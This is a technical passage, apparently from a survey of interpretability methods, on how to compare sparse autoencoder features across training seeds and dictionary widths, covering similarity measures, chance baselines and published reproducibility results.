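Evaluating an SAE on text unlike its training data can also distort its activations. A TopK SAE keeps up to $k$ features active on every input, however unfamiliar. If its dictionary has no good feature for program code, features learned for something else will be active on code, and the correlation will include their activations like any others.

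### When direction and activation disagree

The two kinds of comparison usually agree, though there are systematic exceptions. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe features from examples of text that activated them. For one pair with a cosine similarity of 0.75, the model described both features as responding to percent signs. For a pair with a similarity of 0.27, it described one as responding to articles and other common words in legal language, and the other as responding to punctuation and short connecting words.

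One arises when the presence of one concept always implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". Let $z_i$ and $a_i$ be the activation and direction of the animal feature, and $z_j$ and $a_j$ those of the dog feature. Peng and colleagues point out that, for any $\lambda \geq 0$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

The right-hand side describes a second dictionary that produces exactly the same vectors. It differs from the first only in the direction of the dog feature and in how strongly the animal feature activates, which is higher when a dog is present. Because a dog is always an animal, each feature is active on the same inputs in both dictionaries.

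For example, let the animal direction be $(1, 0)$ and the dog direction $(0, 1)$, and suppose that a text about a dog activates both features at 1, so their sum is $(1, 1)$. With $\lambda = 2$, the animal feature's activation on this text becomes 3 and the dog feature's direction becomes $(-2, 1)$. The sum is still $3 \cdot (1, 0) + 1 \cdot (-2, 1) = (1, 1)$. The two dog features have an activation correlation of 1 but a cosine similarity of only 0.45, so comparing directions would miss the match. The two animal features have a cosine similarity of 1, but their activation correlation is about 0.89 if the features are rare and half of the animal texts are about dogs.

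Training a TopK SAE does not favor either of these dictionaries over the other, since both reconstruct the vectors perfectly with the same number of active features. For concepts nested in this way, the theory of Peng and colleagues therefore predicts when the features activate but not their directions.

The opposite disagreement arises when two features have the same decoder direction but different encoder vectors or thresholds. Suppose two JumpReLU features have the same encoder and decoder vectors, and the encoder gives the values 1 through 10 on ten tokens and negative values everywhere else. If one feature has a threshold of 0.5 and the other 7.5, the first is active on all ten tokens and the second on only three. The cosine similarity of their decoder vectors is 1, and the correlation between their activations is still about 0.80 in a large sample, because the shared tokens are the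 ones with the strongest activations.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used artificial data with known features to argue that evaluations based on cosine similarity conflate a claim about the decoder's directions with one about the encoder's behavior. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, longer training makes the decoders of different runs more alike, but agreement in activations and downstream effects lags behind. The paper recommends reporting activation agreement on held-out data alongside decoder similarity.

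### Finding candidate pairs in large dictionaries

Two dictionaries of width 131,072 have about 17 billion pairs of features. For cosine similarity, each pair requires comparing two vectors with a few thousand entries. For activation correlation, Peng and colleagues had records with one entry for each of about 90 million texts. Most of the entries are zero, which reduces the work, but comparing every pair still takes a lot of computation.

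They therefore compress each record with CountSketch, which randomly assigns each text to one of 512 buckets and gives it a random sign, plus or minus. For each feature, it then adds up the signed activations in each bucket, which reduces 90 million numbers to 512. Both dictionaries use the same buckets and signs, so features that activate on the same texts get similar sketches. Different texts often land in the same bucket, but their random signs make the errors cancel on average. For two unrelated features, the estimated similarity is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.04.

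The sketches are accurate enough to find likely partners but not to decide close cases. Peng and colleagues use them to propose 32 candidates for each feature, searching from A to B and from B to A. They then calculate the candidates' true correlations on all the texts, keep the best five for each feature in each direction, and run the matching on the pairs whose correlations are above the threshold.

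This procedure can miss real matches but can't create false ones, so it gives a lower bound on the number of matches. The direction comparisons check every pair, so missed matches may explain a little of the gap between the two measures. In one embedding model, 72.6 percent of the features in a dictionary of width 4,096 had a match by direction in every larger dictionary, compared with 59.7 percent by activation. In the other model, the figures were 69.4 and 66.4 percent.

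### Overlap of active inputs

A simpler measure is the Jaccard overlap, which depends only on where the features activate, not how strongly. It is the number of inputs on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. In the threshold example, the overlap is 3/10, or 0.30, although the correlation is 0.80. For the two dog features, it is 1.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses activation overlap because the SAEs it introduces have decoder vectors that are mostly zeros. Such a vector can't have a high cosine similarity with one whose entries are all similar in size. For example, a vector with 16 equal entries and 1,008 zeros has a similarity of at most 0.125 with a vector of 1,024 entries of equal size. The two features might still detect the same thing, and overlap can show this. However, rare features tend to have low overlap by chance, so the scores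 need a baseline that accounts for rarity.

Correlation and Jaccard overlap are both poor at detecting when one feature is a narrower version of another. Suppose a broad feature is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens and a narrow one on 10 of those 100, all with an activation of 1. Their correlation is 0.31 and their overlap is 0.10, so they would look like a poor match on both measures, even though the broad feature is active on every token that activates the narrow one.

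To detect such cases, Bricken and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity of two features' activations using only the tokens on which one of them was active, repeated this for the other feature, and took the higher result. In this example, the result is 1. Peng and colleagues measured the share of one feature's active inputs that also activated the other. They used this to find hierarchies within a single dictionary, such as food, potatoes and hash browns. The same calculation between two dictionaries could help show whether a feature is missing or has been split.

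### Can one feature replace the other?

Even features that agree in direction and activation might affect the network differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by removing matched features one at a time from two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector per patch. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings and matched their features by decoder direction with the Hungarian algorithm. To remove a feature, Li subtracted its activation times its decoder vector at every patch, then ran the rest of the model. Li counted a feature and its partner as interchangeable if removing each one changed the output in ways that differed by no more than half the size of the first change.

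In the three settings, 12, 41 and 70 percent of the matched pairs passed the test. Every pair that passed had cosine similarities above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder vectors, which is close to the strict standard that Paulo and Belrose use for a shared feature. But 11 to 41 percent of the pairs that met this standard failed the test. As a check, Li shuffled the encoder vectors and biases among the features of an SAE while leaving the decoder vectors in place. Every matched pair then had a decoder similarity of exactly 1, and none of the 640 pairs tested passed.

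We can see why the usual threshold is too loose for this purpose by comparing what the two features add at the layer itself. Let $d^A$ and $d^B$ be their unit-length decoder vectors. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

$$\frac{\sum_n \lVert b_n d^B - a_n d^A \rVert^2}{\sum_n a_n^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors and $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the activation records. For rare features, $\rho$ nearly equals the activation correlation. The ratio $r$ compares the overall size of the second feature's activations with that of the first. Correlation does not measure this difference in size. The formula follows from expanding the square.

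For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is lowest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. Two features with a decoder similarity of 0.7 therefore have an error of at least 0.51, even if they activate in perfect proportion. Li's limit of half the size corresponds to a squared error of 0.25, so meeting it requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. A match at 0.7 may be good evidence that two SAEs found related features, but it doesn't make the features interchangeable.

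Predictions of the full test's result from this error at the layer were wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on encoder and decoder similarity, with thresholds fitted to a separate setting, was wrong for 57 to 86 pairs. One pair had a small error at the layer (0.18) but a large one at the output (0.45), and the gap persisted on new images, so later layers can magnify a small difference.

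Replacing a feature might also fail because the other SAE has split it into several. Li tested this by replacing each feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. This raised the number of successful replacements by at most 62 out of 2,560, so splitting explains few of the failures. Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images per setting, and the percentages could be quite different for language models.

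Bricken and colleagues compared downstream effects in their one-layer language models by estimating how much each feature raised or lowered the score of every possible next token. These effects often correlated much less than the activations did. For the two Arabic features, the correlation between effects was only 0.23. Two features that predict the period after a journal abbreviation had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation between their effects. Both strongly raised the period's score, and the negative correlation came from small effects on tokens that were already unlikely. When Bricken and colleagues counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, the results agreed well with activation correlation.

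The right measure depends on what we want to know about two features:

| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine similarity | Do they write in the same direction? | When and how strongly they activate |
| Activation correlation | Do their activations rise and fall together on this text? | Direction and overall scale |
| Jaccard overlap | Are they active on the same inputs? | Direction and strength |
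| Share of one feature's active inputs that activate the other | Is one a narrower version of the other? | Direction and strength |
| Comparison of removals | Do they have the same effect on the network's output? | Inputs outside the test set |

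## How much similarity chance alone produces

If two dictionaries are unrelated, the average cosine similarity between their features will be close to 0. But MMCS and match rates use only each feature's best match, and the best of several thousand unrelated candidates will be somewhat similar by chance. An MMCS of 0.3 can therefore mean that two dictionaries share some features, or it can be what random vectors would give, depending mostly on the number of dimensions.

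### The best of many random directions

Let $u$ be a fixed unit vector in $d$ dimensions, and let $v$ be a unit vector drawn uniformly from all directions. We can draw $v$ by taking $d$ independent standard normal numbers $g_1, \dots, g_d$ and dividing the resulting vector $g$ by its length. If we choose the axes so that $u$ lies along the first one, the cosine similarity of $u$ and $v$ is $g_1 / \lVert g \rVert$. For large $d$, the length of $g$ is close to $\sqrt{d}$, so the similarity is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.036. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves a precise version of the saying that random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

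Now draw $m$ such vectors. The probability that any one of them has a similarity above $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$, if we ignore a factor that changes slowly, so we expect about $m\,e^{-dt^2/2}$ of them above $t$. The largest similarity should be near the value of $t$ at which we expect just one. Setting the expression equal to 1 and solving for $t$ gives

$$c_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}$$

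For example, the small language model GPT-2 has layers of 768 dimensions, and a dictionary 16 times as wide has 12,288 features. The natural logarithm of 12,288 is 9.42, so the estimate is $\sqrt{18.83/768}$, or about 0.16, which is more than four times the standard deviation of a single random similarity.

The number of dimensions matters much more than the width. Doubling the width raises the estimate from 0.157 to 0.162, while halving the dimensions raises it to 0.221. Using absolute similarities, as Jedryszek and Crook do, has about the same effect as doubling the width, because each vector can then match in either of two directions.

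Two random dictionaries of this size form about 151 million pairs of features, and even the closest pair would have a similarity of only about 0.2. Uniformly random directions in 768 dimensions will therefore essentially never produce a match above 0.7.

### Where the estimate fails

The factor we ignored makes the estimate somewhat too high. Including it lowers the average best similarity in the GPT-2 example from 0.16 to 0.14. The estimate also breaks down when $\ln m$ is not small compared with $d$. For 12,288 vectors in 10 dimensions, it gives 1.37, which is impossible for a cosine. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derives a version that works for any number of dimensions:

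$$c_{\max} \approx \sqrt{1 - m^{-2/(d-1)}}$$

This gives 0.94 in 10 dimensions and again about 0.16 in 768.

Real dictionaries from different seeds can score far above these levels. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 16 times as many features as dimensions on four language models. They measured the similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbor in another seed's dictionary. The table compares their averages with the chance levels calculated for dictionaries with the same number of features and dimensions.

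| Model | Dimensions | Width | Simple estimate | With the ignored factor | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 8,192 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12,288 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 12,288 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 16,384 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

The assumption that directions are uniformly random is a bigger problem than the approximation. A layer's activations are concentrated in some directions, and two SAEs trained on them may both concentrate their features in those directions. Unrelated features would then be closer to each other than uniformly random directions are.

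Gerasimov and colleagues used effective rank to measure how evenly the decoder vectors of their GPT-2 SAEs spread over the 768 dimensions. Effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of vectors uses in practice. The features that reappeared in nearly every run had an effective rank of about 80 percent of the full dimension, and those that reappeared in almost none had 59 to 65 percent. Treating the lowest figure as a space of about 450 dimensions raises the simple estimate for 12,288 features from 0.16 to 0.20.

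This correction is too small to explain similarities above 0.7. By Zhang's formula, similarity from chance would reach 0.7 only if all 12,288 directions lay in a space of about 29 dimensions. But it would reach 0.3 in a space of about 200 dimensions, so concentration in so few dimensions could account for much of a low score.

### Reporting scores relative to chance

Liu (2026), in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, calculated the chance level of MMCS from the same statistics of random unit vectors. The predictions were within 0.03 percent of the scores measured for random dictionaries in 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

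Liu first applied this to a small transformer with 128-dimensional layers that does arithmetic modulo 113. The SAEs' reconstruction error leveled off within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). At that point, dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their MMCS kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and settled at 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. This puts chance at about 0.30, the value expected for roughly 2,000 random directions in 128 dimensions.

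So good reconstruction doesn't show that two runs have learned the same features. Someone who compared seeds at epoch 20 might conclude that the network has no reproducible features, when the SAEs only needed more training. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar pattern in SAEs trained with limited computation on stored activations, where reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5 percent of chance.

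Liu found the same delay in three Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. On layer 21 of the largest model, Liu varied the width from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank. With enough training, stability reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance at every width, although it had seemed to depend on this ratio crossing a threshold.

The Pythia dictionaries probably agreed less than those of the arithmetic model, even though their scores were higher multiples of chance. Chance is at most about 0.12 for these widths in 1,024 dimensions, so even 4.7 times chance is an MMCS below 0.6, compared with 0.73 for the arithmetic model. A perfect score would be only 3.3 times chance in the arithmetic model but more than 8 times chance in Pythia-410M, so the raw score and the chance level together are more informative than their ratio.

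The chance level can also help interpret older results. The post *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* described features whose maximum similarities clustered near 0.3 and 1, and speculated that the lower cluster consisted of dead neurons or artifacts of noise. In a layer of 128 dimensions, chance alone would produce maximum similarities of about 0.3.

*PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, interprets an average matched similarity of about 0.35 as a sign that different seeds find different but equally valid decompositions. That score needs to be compared with the similarity produced by chance, which depends on the number of dimensions. If we match each of 512 random directions to its nearest neighbor in another random set of 512, the average similarity is about 0.37 in 64 dimensions and 0.13 in 512 dimensions.

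A score far above chance can still be misleading. Some training procedures resample dead features, giving them new weights so they can start learning again. In Liu's arithmetic model, resampling pushed the MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the score then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to the training dynamics rather than to learned structure. Both runs may have reset many dead features toward the same poorly reconstructed inputs, which would briefly make those features nearly identical. Comparison with random directions would not reveal this effect, since 0.888 is about three times their score.

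### Baselines that keep more of the real structure

Other baselines preserve more of the structure that real dictionaries share. Lim and colleagues kept both trained dictionaries but rotated one by a random orthogonal matrix. This preserves every angle within the rotated dictionary, and therefore any tight clusters, but destroys its relation to the other one. No pair had a similarity above 0.7 after the rotation. Zhang's result explains why clusters don't increase chance similarity. The formula is an upper limit for any arrangement of the $m$ vectors, as long as the vector we compare them with is uniformly random. Clustered vectors cover some of the same directions, so they cover fewer directions in total.

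A random rotation also removes the tendency of both dictionaries to favor the same directions. To keep that tendency, we can train SAEs on artificial activations that have the same variances and correlations between neurons as the real ones but are otherwise random. Li did this for two of the three vision-model settings and repeated the feature-removal test, pairing each real feature with its partner in an SAE trained on the artificial activations. Only 1 of 5,120 pairs passed, compared with more than half of the pairs between SAEs trained on real activations. Li also tried SAEs whose decoder vectors were fixed at their random starting values while the encoder trained, and no pair passed. Pairs pass only if removing each feature has nearly the same effect, so these results don't measure how similar the directions were.

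Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated their SAE training on activations from a GPT-2 with random weights, which has the same architecture as the trained model but has learned nothing. They call this a "dead-salmon" baseline, after a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead salmon because it tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests.

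A feature counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and as unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. With the trained GPT-2, a large share of features was stable. With the random GPT-2, this share fell sharply and most features were unstable. The SAE training procedure therefore does not produce stable features from every network. All seeds also shared the same data order, which Lim and colleagues suspect makes dictionaries easier to match, but this does not seem to be enough to make features stable.

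Automatic explanations were much worse at distinguishing the two networks. A language model writes a description of each feature, and the description's score depends on how well it predicts whether the feature is active in new text. The SAEs trained on the random GPT-2 could still get high scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested Pythia models of many sizes and found that, in many settings, random and trained networks gave similar explanation scores and similar reconstruction quality. This can happen because even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a feature can respond reliably to a particular word, and a description such as "the word 'Tuesday'" is easy to test.

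*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the network and found a similar result. SAEs with feature directions or activation patterns constrained to random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A convincing explanation of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature would reappear in another run.

| Baseline | What it has in common with the real comparison | What a score well above it rules out |
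|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Width and number of dimensions | The agreement comes only from choosing the best of many partners |
| Randomly rotated dictionary | Also the angles within each dictionary | It comes from clusters within the dictionaries |
| SAE trained on matched noise | Variances and correlations of the activations, and the training procedure | It comes from both SAEs favoring the same high-variance directions |
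| SAEs trained on a random network | Text, architecture and training procedure | It would appear whether or not the network had learned anything |

### Chance levels for activations

Activation correlation needs its own baseline because feature activations, unlike the components of random directions, are mostly zeros. If features are independent and each is active on 10 of 10,000 tokens, always with an activation of 1, a given feature shares exactly one active token with about 120 of the 12,288 features in an unrelated dictionary, for a correlation of 0.10 with each. It also has about a 40 percent chance of sharing two active tokens with at least one feature in that dictionary, for a correlation of 0.20. The formula for random directions, with the 10,000 tokens as dimensions, gives a best correlation of only 0.04. Features that respond to the same topic are not independent, so chance overlap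 in real text could be higher.

We can avoid much of this problem by choosing partners with one measure and checking them with the other. Lim and colleagues matched features by decoder direction, then correlated their activations on 1.31 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 at the two lower sparsity levels they tested ($k = 64$ and $k = 128$). For randomly chosen features that were active equally often, it was at most 0.03. One random feature is a fair comparison because they didn't choose the matched partners by searching for the highest activation correlation.

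### What a threshold hides

In 768 dimensions, chance will essentially never produce a similarity of 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.7, a pair at 0.5 counts as unmatched, just like a pair at 0.1. A feature without a match may therefore still be clearly similar to a feature in the other dictionary.

Suppose that in each of two comparisons, half the features have partners with a similarity of 0.9. The other half have partners at 0.65 in the first comparison and 0.14 in the second. At a threshold of 0.7, both match rates are 50 percent. If we lower the threshold to 0.6, the first rises to 100 percent and the second stays at 50 percent.

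A threshold sweep repeats the count over a range of thresholds and shows the match rate as a curve. Plotting the same curve for a baseline shows where the real dictionaries differ from it. Gerasimov and colleagues did this for the trained and random GPT-2, and the trained network kept a large stable share over a wide range of thresholds. The contrast between the networks therefore doesn't depend on the choice of 0.7. However, the set of features counted as stable depends on both that threshold and the 95 percent cutoff for reappearance. *PhysSAE* instead reports match rates at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which show how many matches are very close but not how many features just missed 0.7.

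Another option is to take the threshold from a baseline. In the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, only 1.0 to 4.4 percent of features matched between seeds at a threshold of 0.7 when $k = 256$ features were active at a time. To test whether this threshold was too strict, they calculated the highest similarity between a feature and several randomly chosen others at each sparsity level, repeated this to get a distribution, and used its 95th percentile as the new threshold. The match rate at $k = 256$ rose to between 12.6 and 15 percent. At $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, it was between 65.7 and 83.5 percent.

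This threshold is lenient because the best match among several random features is usually less similar than the best among 8,192, the number searched for each real match. Some of the added matches could therefore be due to chance. Even so, the rate at $k = 256$ stayed far below the others, so an overly strict threshold can't explain the difference.

### Pairs of runs are not independent

Three SAEs with different seeds give three pairs to compare, five give ten, and 96 give 4,560. Each run appears in many pairs, so treating each pair as a separate observation makes the margin of error too small. If one of five runs goes badly, for example, it lowers four of the ten scores.

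We can estimate how much this matters with a simple model. Suppose that the score of runs $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j$$

where $\mu$ is the average score and $a_i$ is how much run $i$ tends to raise or lower its scores. If the $a_i$ are independent with variance $\sigma_a^2$, each score has variance $2\sigma_a^2$. The average over all pairs of $n$ runs is $\mu$ plus twice the average of the $a_i$, so its variance is $4\sigma_a^2/n$. This is the variance we would get from $n/2$ independent scores. In this model, the 4,560 pairs from 96 runs are worth only 48 independent pairs, and the three pairs from three runs are worth one and a half. Real scores also contain some variation specific to each pair, which makes the loss less severe.

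Comparing two dictionaries of 12,288 features can give a precise match rate for that pair, but it is still only one comparison between two seeds, however many features the dictionaries have.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* treats the scores of different pairs as dependent because pairs can share a run. For some of the comparisons, Li left out one run at a time, with all its pairs, to see how much the result changed. To calculate the margins of error, Li resampled features and kept all the pairs of a feature together. The SAEs stayed fixed, so these margins show how much the results depend on the choice of features, but not how much they would change with five new seeds.

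Gerasimov and colleagues avoid part of the problem by fixing one run and counting how many of the other 95 runs contain each of its features. Given a feature, the 95 results are independent because each depends on a different run. For a feature that reappears half the time, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 5 percentage points. The average over all features still depends on the fixed run, so they repeat the analysis with five different fixed runs and report how much the results vary.

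## How much dictionaries change when the data stay the same

To tell whether the training text changed a dictionary, we need to know how much the dictionary would have changed anyway. Researchers usually measure this with a same-data baseline, the match rate between dictionaries trained on the same text with different seeds. If two runs on the same text share half of their features, a match rate of 50 percent between runs on different texts is no evidence that the text mattered. Published baselines range from a few percent to more than 90 percent, depending on the dictionary's width, sparsity level, architecture and length of training.

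### A different seed

Paulo and Belrose released the best-known measurement in January 2025. Two of their SAEs for Pythia 160M, trained on the same 8 billion tokens but with different initial weights, shared 42 percent of their 32,768 features under their strict rule for encoder and decoder vectors. For Llama 3 8B, which has about 50 times as many parameters, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30 percent.

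The distribution of similarities had two peaks, one at a high value and one at a low value. Similarity averaged 0.72 for features that had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, and 0.33 for the rest.

A feature missing from one run might turn up in another, so Paulo and Belrose matched all 36 pairs of their nine SAEs. About 35 percent of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight. Features must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear, because if each had the same independent 42 percent chance in every new run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3 percent, would be missing from all eight. The share found in only one run fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fit the decline better than one that falls to zero, so more seeds would probably not find a match for every feature.

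Some of the unmatched features still looked meaningful. Automatic explanations of the features scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, and features found in more runs tended to score higher. But one feature with a score of 0.87 responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other run had no similar feature. Its assigned match, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

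The most frequently active features usually had partners in all eight other runs, and the rarest usually had none. However, many features with no partners were active more often than some that had partners in all eight.

### The probability that a feature reappears

With 96 seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues could estimate this probability for each feature separately. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and $k = 64$ on layer 7 of GPT-2, using a billion tokens of web text. For feature $i$ of a fixed anchor run, the estimate is the share of the other 95 runs that contain a close neighbor:

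$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(s)}\right) \geq 0.7 \right\}$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the feature's decoder vector in the anchor run, $d_j^{(s)}$ is the decoder vector of feature $j$ in run $s$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.

The average of $\hat{p}_i$ over all features was about 0.75. This equals the average match rate between the anchor and the other runs, so a typical pair of runs shared about 75 percent of its features. Paulo and Belrose found a much lower figure, 42 percent, but the two studies differ in several ways. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, used dictionaries half as wide, and studied a different model. They also studied the running total that passes from layer to layer, rather than the output of one block.

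About 52 percent of the features were stable (found in at least 95 percent of the other runs), about 10 percent were unstable (found in at most 5 percent), and the remaining 38 percent were in between.

According to automatic explanations, unstable features mostly responded to spelling, for example to words starting with "Div". Stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or topics, for example to reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the explanations for unstable features and 11 percent of those for stable ones. The language model GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their explanations alone with 88 percent accuracy.

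Unstable features also contributed less to reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues measured both after switching off either a set of stable features or four times as many unstable ones. A stable feature was active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average and an unstable one on 0.18 percent, so the factor of four more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage. A match rate that counts every feature equally can therefore exaggerate how differently two SAEs represent the main content of the activations.

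As the training budget grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then leveled off near 8 percent. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, though more and more slowly. In Liu's training curves, agreement kept rising long after reconstruction had stopped improving, so a baseline from a short run can be much too low.

### Different features in the same subspace

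When a feature fails to reappear, the other run may have ignored that part of the activation space, or it may have divided it up differently. Suppose that one SAE has four perpendicular features with unit vectors $e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4$, and another has

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4), \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2 - e_3 - e_4), \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 - e_2 + e_3 - e_4), \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 - e_2 - e_3 + e_4)$$

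Every vector in one set has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every vector in the other, so the match rate at a threshold of 0.7 is zero, even though both sets span the same four-dimensional subspace.

To look for this in real SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues took the unstable features of one run and found the $r$ perpendicular directions that capture as much of their decoder vectors as possible. They then calculated how much of another run's unstable features the same directions capture:

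$$\text{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\lVert P_a(r)\, X_s \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s \rVert_F^2}$$

The columns of $X_s$ are the decoder vectors of the unstable features in run $s$, and $P_a(r)$ projects them onto the $r$ directions from run $a$. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. A result of 1 would mean that the directions capture the decoder vectors completely. Directions from another run captured nearly as much as the run's own. A classifier trained to recognize unstable features from their decoder vectors in one run worked almost as well in other runs. Unstable features therefore tend to occupy the same region of the space in every run, even though they point in different directions within it.

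Sparsity would normally determine how a dictionary divides up a subspace. An input that consists of $e_1$ alone needs one feature from the first set above and all four from the second, so training would favor the first. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model in which sparsity does not determine the division. Each artificial activation has 32 dimensions and is the sum of eight features from a list of 100. Eighty of the features have directions spread over the whole space, and the other 20 lie in one plane. If all 100 are equally likely, an average of 1.6 of the eight come from the plane. However many do, their sum is a single vector in the plane, which two suitable directions can reconstruct. Many sets of directions would work, so the true 20 cannot be identified from the reconstruction error or the sparsity level.

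SAEs trained on this data found the 80 spread-out features almost perfectly in nearly every run. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, but the subspaces they spanned in different runs were clearly more similar than random subspaces.

The explanation does not fully account for the result. Twenty directions spaced evenly around a plane would be 18 degrees apart, so any direction in the plane would be within 9 degrees of one of them. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 counts directions up to 46 degrees apart as matches, so every feature would reappear. A reappearance probability of 0.25 therefore implies that many learned features lie partly outside the plane or are concentrated in one part of it.

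GPT-2 also differs greatly from the synthetic model. Its unstable features have an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of 768 dimensions, whereas the synthetic model's lie in a single plane. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture 65 percent of any vector's squared length on average, so a shared subspace of that size constrains individual features much less than a shared plane would. Gerasimov and colleagues present the synthetic model as one way that instability can arise and don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

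In the synthetic case, they could partly recover the true features from the SAE's errors. They selected inputs on which exactly one unstable feature was active and added that feature's contribution back to the reconstruction error. If the SAE has learned the stable features correctly, the result is close to one of the true features in the plane, and clustering many of these results gives an estimate of each true feature. This improved the match with the true features, but the method is not yet ready for real SAEs. It requires knowing how many true features there are, and retraining the encoder around the corrected directions did not improve reconstruction.

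### Width

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Google's embedding model gemini-embedding-2 to measure how agreement depends on width. At three widths, they trained a second SAE with a different seed and counted one-to-one matches between decoder vectors at a threshold of 0.7. They also counted persistent features, which have a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to a width of 131,072.

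| Width | $k$ | Matched in a second seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

The match rate between seeds falls sharply at the largest width, but the number of matched features keeps growing. Widening the dictionary from 4,096 to 32,768 features added about 14,000 matched features and about 14,000 unmatched ones. Some of the drop in match rate may be due to $k$, which also doubled at that step. Each rate comes from a single pair of seeds.

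A larger dictionary also starts from different weights, so the match rate between seeds is the natural baseline for persistence. At width 512, 8 percent of features had no match in a second seed, while 41 percent lacked a match in at least one of the eight larger dictionaries. Most of that loss must come from the change in width. At width 32,768, 46 percent had no match in a second seed and 52 percent lacked a match in at least one of the two larger dictionaries, so changing the width added little to the loss. Persistence hardly depended on the seed. When Peng and colleagues repeated the count starting from the second SAE at each width, they got 57.2, 72.7 and 48.8 percent.

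Persistent features also tended to be more prevalent. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 percent of the time.

Other results on width are mixed. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs for Pythia 160M agreed less across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the width from 16,384 to 65,536 at three layers in each of three models. In Gemma 2 2B, the stable share fell at all three layers, including from 68 to 51 percent at layer 18. At layer 4 of GPT-2, it rose from 34 to 39 percent, while the unstable share fell from 22 to 9 percent. At layer 7 of Pythia 160M, the unstable share rose from 6 to 47 percent. A baseline measured at one width or layer may therefore be badly wrong for another.

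### Do wider dictionaries add features or combine them?

Leask and colleagues measured how much of a larger dictionary was new compared with a smaller one. They trained eight ReLU SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no neighbor with similarity above 0.7 in the SAE with 768. The other 879 did, but the smaller SAE has only 768 features, so some of them must share a neighbor, as they would if a broad feature had split.

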